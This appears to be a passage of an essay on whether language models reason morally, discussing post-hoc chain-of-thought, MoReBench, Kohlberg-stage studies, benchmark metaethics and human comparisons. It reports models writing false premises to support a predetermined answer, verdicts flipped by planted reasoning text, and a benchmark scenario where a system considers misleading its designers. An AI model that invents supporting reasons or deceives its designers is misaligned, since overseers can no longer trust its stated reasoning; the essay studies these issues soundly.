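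Joshua May, one of the paper's authors according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, defends people's quick intuitions as a form of reasoning. He does not credit models with reasoning without tests, and he and his co-authors want evidence of how and why a model responds to a case before anyone relies on it to allocate organs for transplant.

### Does the written reasoning produce the verdict?

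A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. If it gives a verdict first and an explanation second, the explanation cannot have produced the verdict, although the same internal process may have produced both. In this literal sense, every such explanation is a post hoc justification. Newer "reasoning" models write out their reasoning before they answer, so that reasoning could influence the verdict.

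But an answer can be settled before the reasoning starts. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that, in some tasks, a model's internal activity indicates which answer it will give before it has written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to push the model towards the wrong answer, it sometimes wrote false premises that supported this answer, and sometimes wrote true premises that did not support its conclusion. The tasks were not specifically moral, but the models invented support for an answer much as one of Wheatley and Haidt's hypnotised participants did.

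*MoReBench* (2025) includes an experiment suggesting that language models do respond to moral reasons. Experts wrote arguments for each of the two possible actions in 30 moral dilemmas, and the researchers put these arguments where a model would normally write its own reasoning. Depending on the model, models changed their choice in 81% to 92% of cases when the argument supported the other action, and in about 1% to 10% when it supported the action they had already chosen.

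So text planted there can determine a model's moral verdict. This does not show that the models respond to the quality of the argument, since a model that merely continued whatever text it found there would switch sides just as readily. One could test this by replacing the expert's argument with a bad one for the same action. If the bad argument worked equally well, the models would be following the side the text favors rather than its reasons. The experiment also does not show that a model's own reasoning usually determines its choice, since planted text may overrule an answer the model would otherwise have settled on in advance.

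Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models were more likely to say that both people were to blame, or that neither was, when they had to explain themselves before giving a verdict. Explaining first therefore seems to make some difference, but the verdicts of models that reason at length were not much more stable. On a sample of 1,200 posts, four such models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied the instructions. The models that reconsidered their first thoughts most often did so mainly on difficult posts, where their verdicts also differed most. This rechecking may have been a sensible response to hard cases, but it did not settle them.

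Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that much of language models' moral reasoning is "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned to sound morally mature without the development that normally produces mature moral thought. They had other language models classify over 600 responses by 13 models to six dilemmas, including the one about stealing a drug, using Kohlberg's stages. About half of adults reason mainly at stage 4, appealing to law and social order. But 86% of the models' responses fell into stages 5 and 6, where people appeal to rights and universal principles, and even the smallest models scored this high.

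This is good evidence that the models learned a style, since it would be strange if an 8-billion-parameter model were more morally mature than most adults. It is weaker evidence that they do not reason. Kasat and colleagues infer that the models were not adapting to the problem because each model's stage was nearly the same in every dilemma. But a philosophy professor might also appeal to principles every time and still adapt to the problem, using different principles for a broken promise and a runaway trolley.

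They also found that some models, such as Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage. But Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and someone at any stage could conclude that the man should steal the drug or that he should not. The choices themselves have no stage, so this mismatch does not show a serious inconsistency. It would be stronger evidence of inconsistency if a model argued that life matters more than property and then said that the man should let his wife die.

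### Can a benchmark measure morality?

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that nobody can make one for ethics. Their argument has several parts:

1. To score an answer as morally correct, we need a fact about what is correct.
2. Researchers often use moral dilemmas, but philosophers design dilemmas to have no agreed right answer.
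3. Surveys such as the Moral Machine record what people say they want, and it does not follow that a machine ought to do it.
4. So anyone who treats the survey's answers as correct assumes that there are moral facts and that the survey reveals them. But moral realism is disputed.
5. Even if realism is true, a machine will meet rare situations that no test included, and mistakes there can be serious.

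LaCroix and Luccioni would rather measure whether a system matches a stated set of values, and say whose values they are. This would at least stop a company from advertising its car as ethical because the car's choices matched those of visitors to a website.

The second step applies only to dilemmas. Other moral questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, have an answer that almost everyone accepts. LaCroix and Luccioni could fairly reply that this agreement shows only what people value, but then the dispute is partly about what to call the result, because the same test could measure agreement with values that nearly everyone holds. The fifth step is true of every test. A driving test cannot include every road that a learner will ever use, so a pass does not guarantee safe driving, but it is still some evidence of it.

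*MoReBench* tries to avoid the problem by scoring a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario, a system considers misleading its designers about a counselling service, and one criterion is that the reasoning should take into account the system's obligations to the patients. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and a language model judges whether a response meets it. In tests in 2025, the reasoning of 14 models met an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. A model's overall score was almost unrelated to its scores in mathematics or programming.

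These percentages make the models' reasoning look worse than it is. When experts wrote what they considered high-quality arguments for 30 of the scenarios, those arguments scored only 53% and 55% overall, while the models' reasoning averaged 55%. Each scenario has at least twenty criteria, so a short but sound argument can leave many of them unmet. Also, 83% of the experts behind the criteria were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and someone with a different moral outlook might leave out considerations these experts thought essential.

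The meaning of a model's score depends on one's view of moral judgment. Human raters agreed with about 92% of Delphi's verdicts. A realist cognitivist will treat this as evidence that Delphi is often right, if she has reason to trust the raters, and will want to know whether the raters were mistaken about some of the other 8%. A relativist is usually a cognitivist too, but thinks that moral truth depends on a society's standards. She will say that Delphi is mostly right by the standards of the raters' society, and that the same verdicts might deserve a much lower score by another society's standards. A noncognitivist will take the figure to measure how closely Delphi's verdicts match the attitudes the raters express, and will deny that there is any further fact for Delphi or the raters to get wrong.

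Realists, relativists and noncognitivists can all make more use of a test with variants. Suppose a model condemns the man at the pharmacy when the instructions are in one place and excuses him when they are in another. The realist will say that one of the verdicts must be false, and the relativist will say the same, whichever society's standards we apply. The noncognitivist can object that the model has no stable attitude to the case or, following Hare, that it treats two relevantly similar cases differently. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and likewise recommends paying less attention to whether models match a supposedly correct verdict and more to whether their reasoning is reasonable and consistent.

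But someone still has to decide which differences are relevant, and that is a moral judgment. Nearly everyone will agree about the rain in Leeds. If we make the man at the pharmacy the user's brother, people who value loyalty may expect a milder verdict, while others will call that bias.

### Do people fail in the same ways?

Several of the models' failures have human counterparts. If a failure is just as common in people, it would be unfair to conclude from it that models do not respond to reasons.

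| Models | People |
|---|---|
| Favour inaction in moral dilemmas | Also favour it, but less strongly |
| Tend to answer "no" (except GPT-4o) | Show no such tendency |
| Sometimes judge more harshly after an unpleasant story, especially small models | Judge very slightly more harshly when disgusted, if at all |
| Give different verdicts when asked again | Also do this, often without a new reason |
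| Change sides when researchers replace their reasoning | Often defend survey answers that researchers have reversed |

Shaw and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. They acknowledge that critics question such experiments. Disgust barely affects people's moral judgments, so a 30-point change in Llama-3.2-3B does not reproduce a human weakness.

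The tendency to answer "no" probably also has a different origin. In a 404 Media article, Cheung calls this bias surprising because people do not show it. The paper suggests that companies may have introduced it by training the models to behave the way the companies and their users thought a good chatbot should. If so, training meant to make the models more ethical made their advice less consistent.

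The comparison with reversed survey answers is closer, but the Swedish participants could check the form against their memory of filling it in, and they noticed many of the reversals. A model that starts from planted reasoning has no separate memory of having reasoned differently. A model's mistakes also spread further, because everyone who consults it gets advice with the same bias, whereas people whose friend is too inclined to say no can ask another friend with a different bias.

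A language model may have learned from people to give post hoc justifications. Its training text includes arguments that changed their authors' minds and arguments that people thought of only after deciding. Readers of a letter to a newspaper cannot tell from the text which kind it contains, and often its author does not know either. Training a model to continue such writing does not reward it for distinguishing the two. The model can learn from good arguments that people in a queue have a claim to their places, while also learning from the rest how to defend a verdict it would have given anyway.
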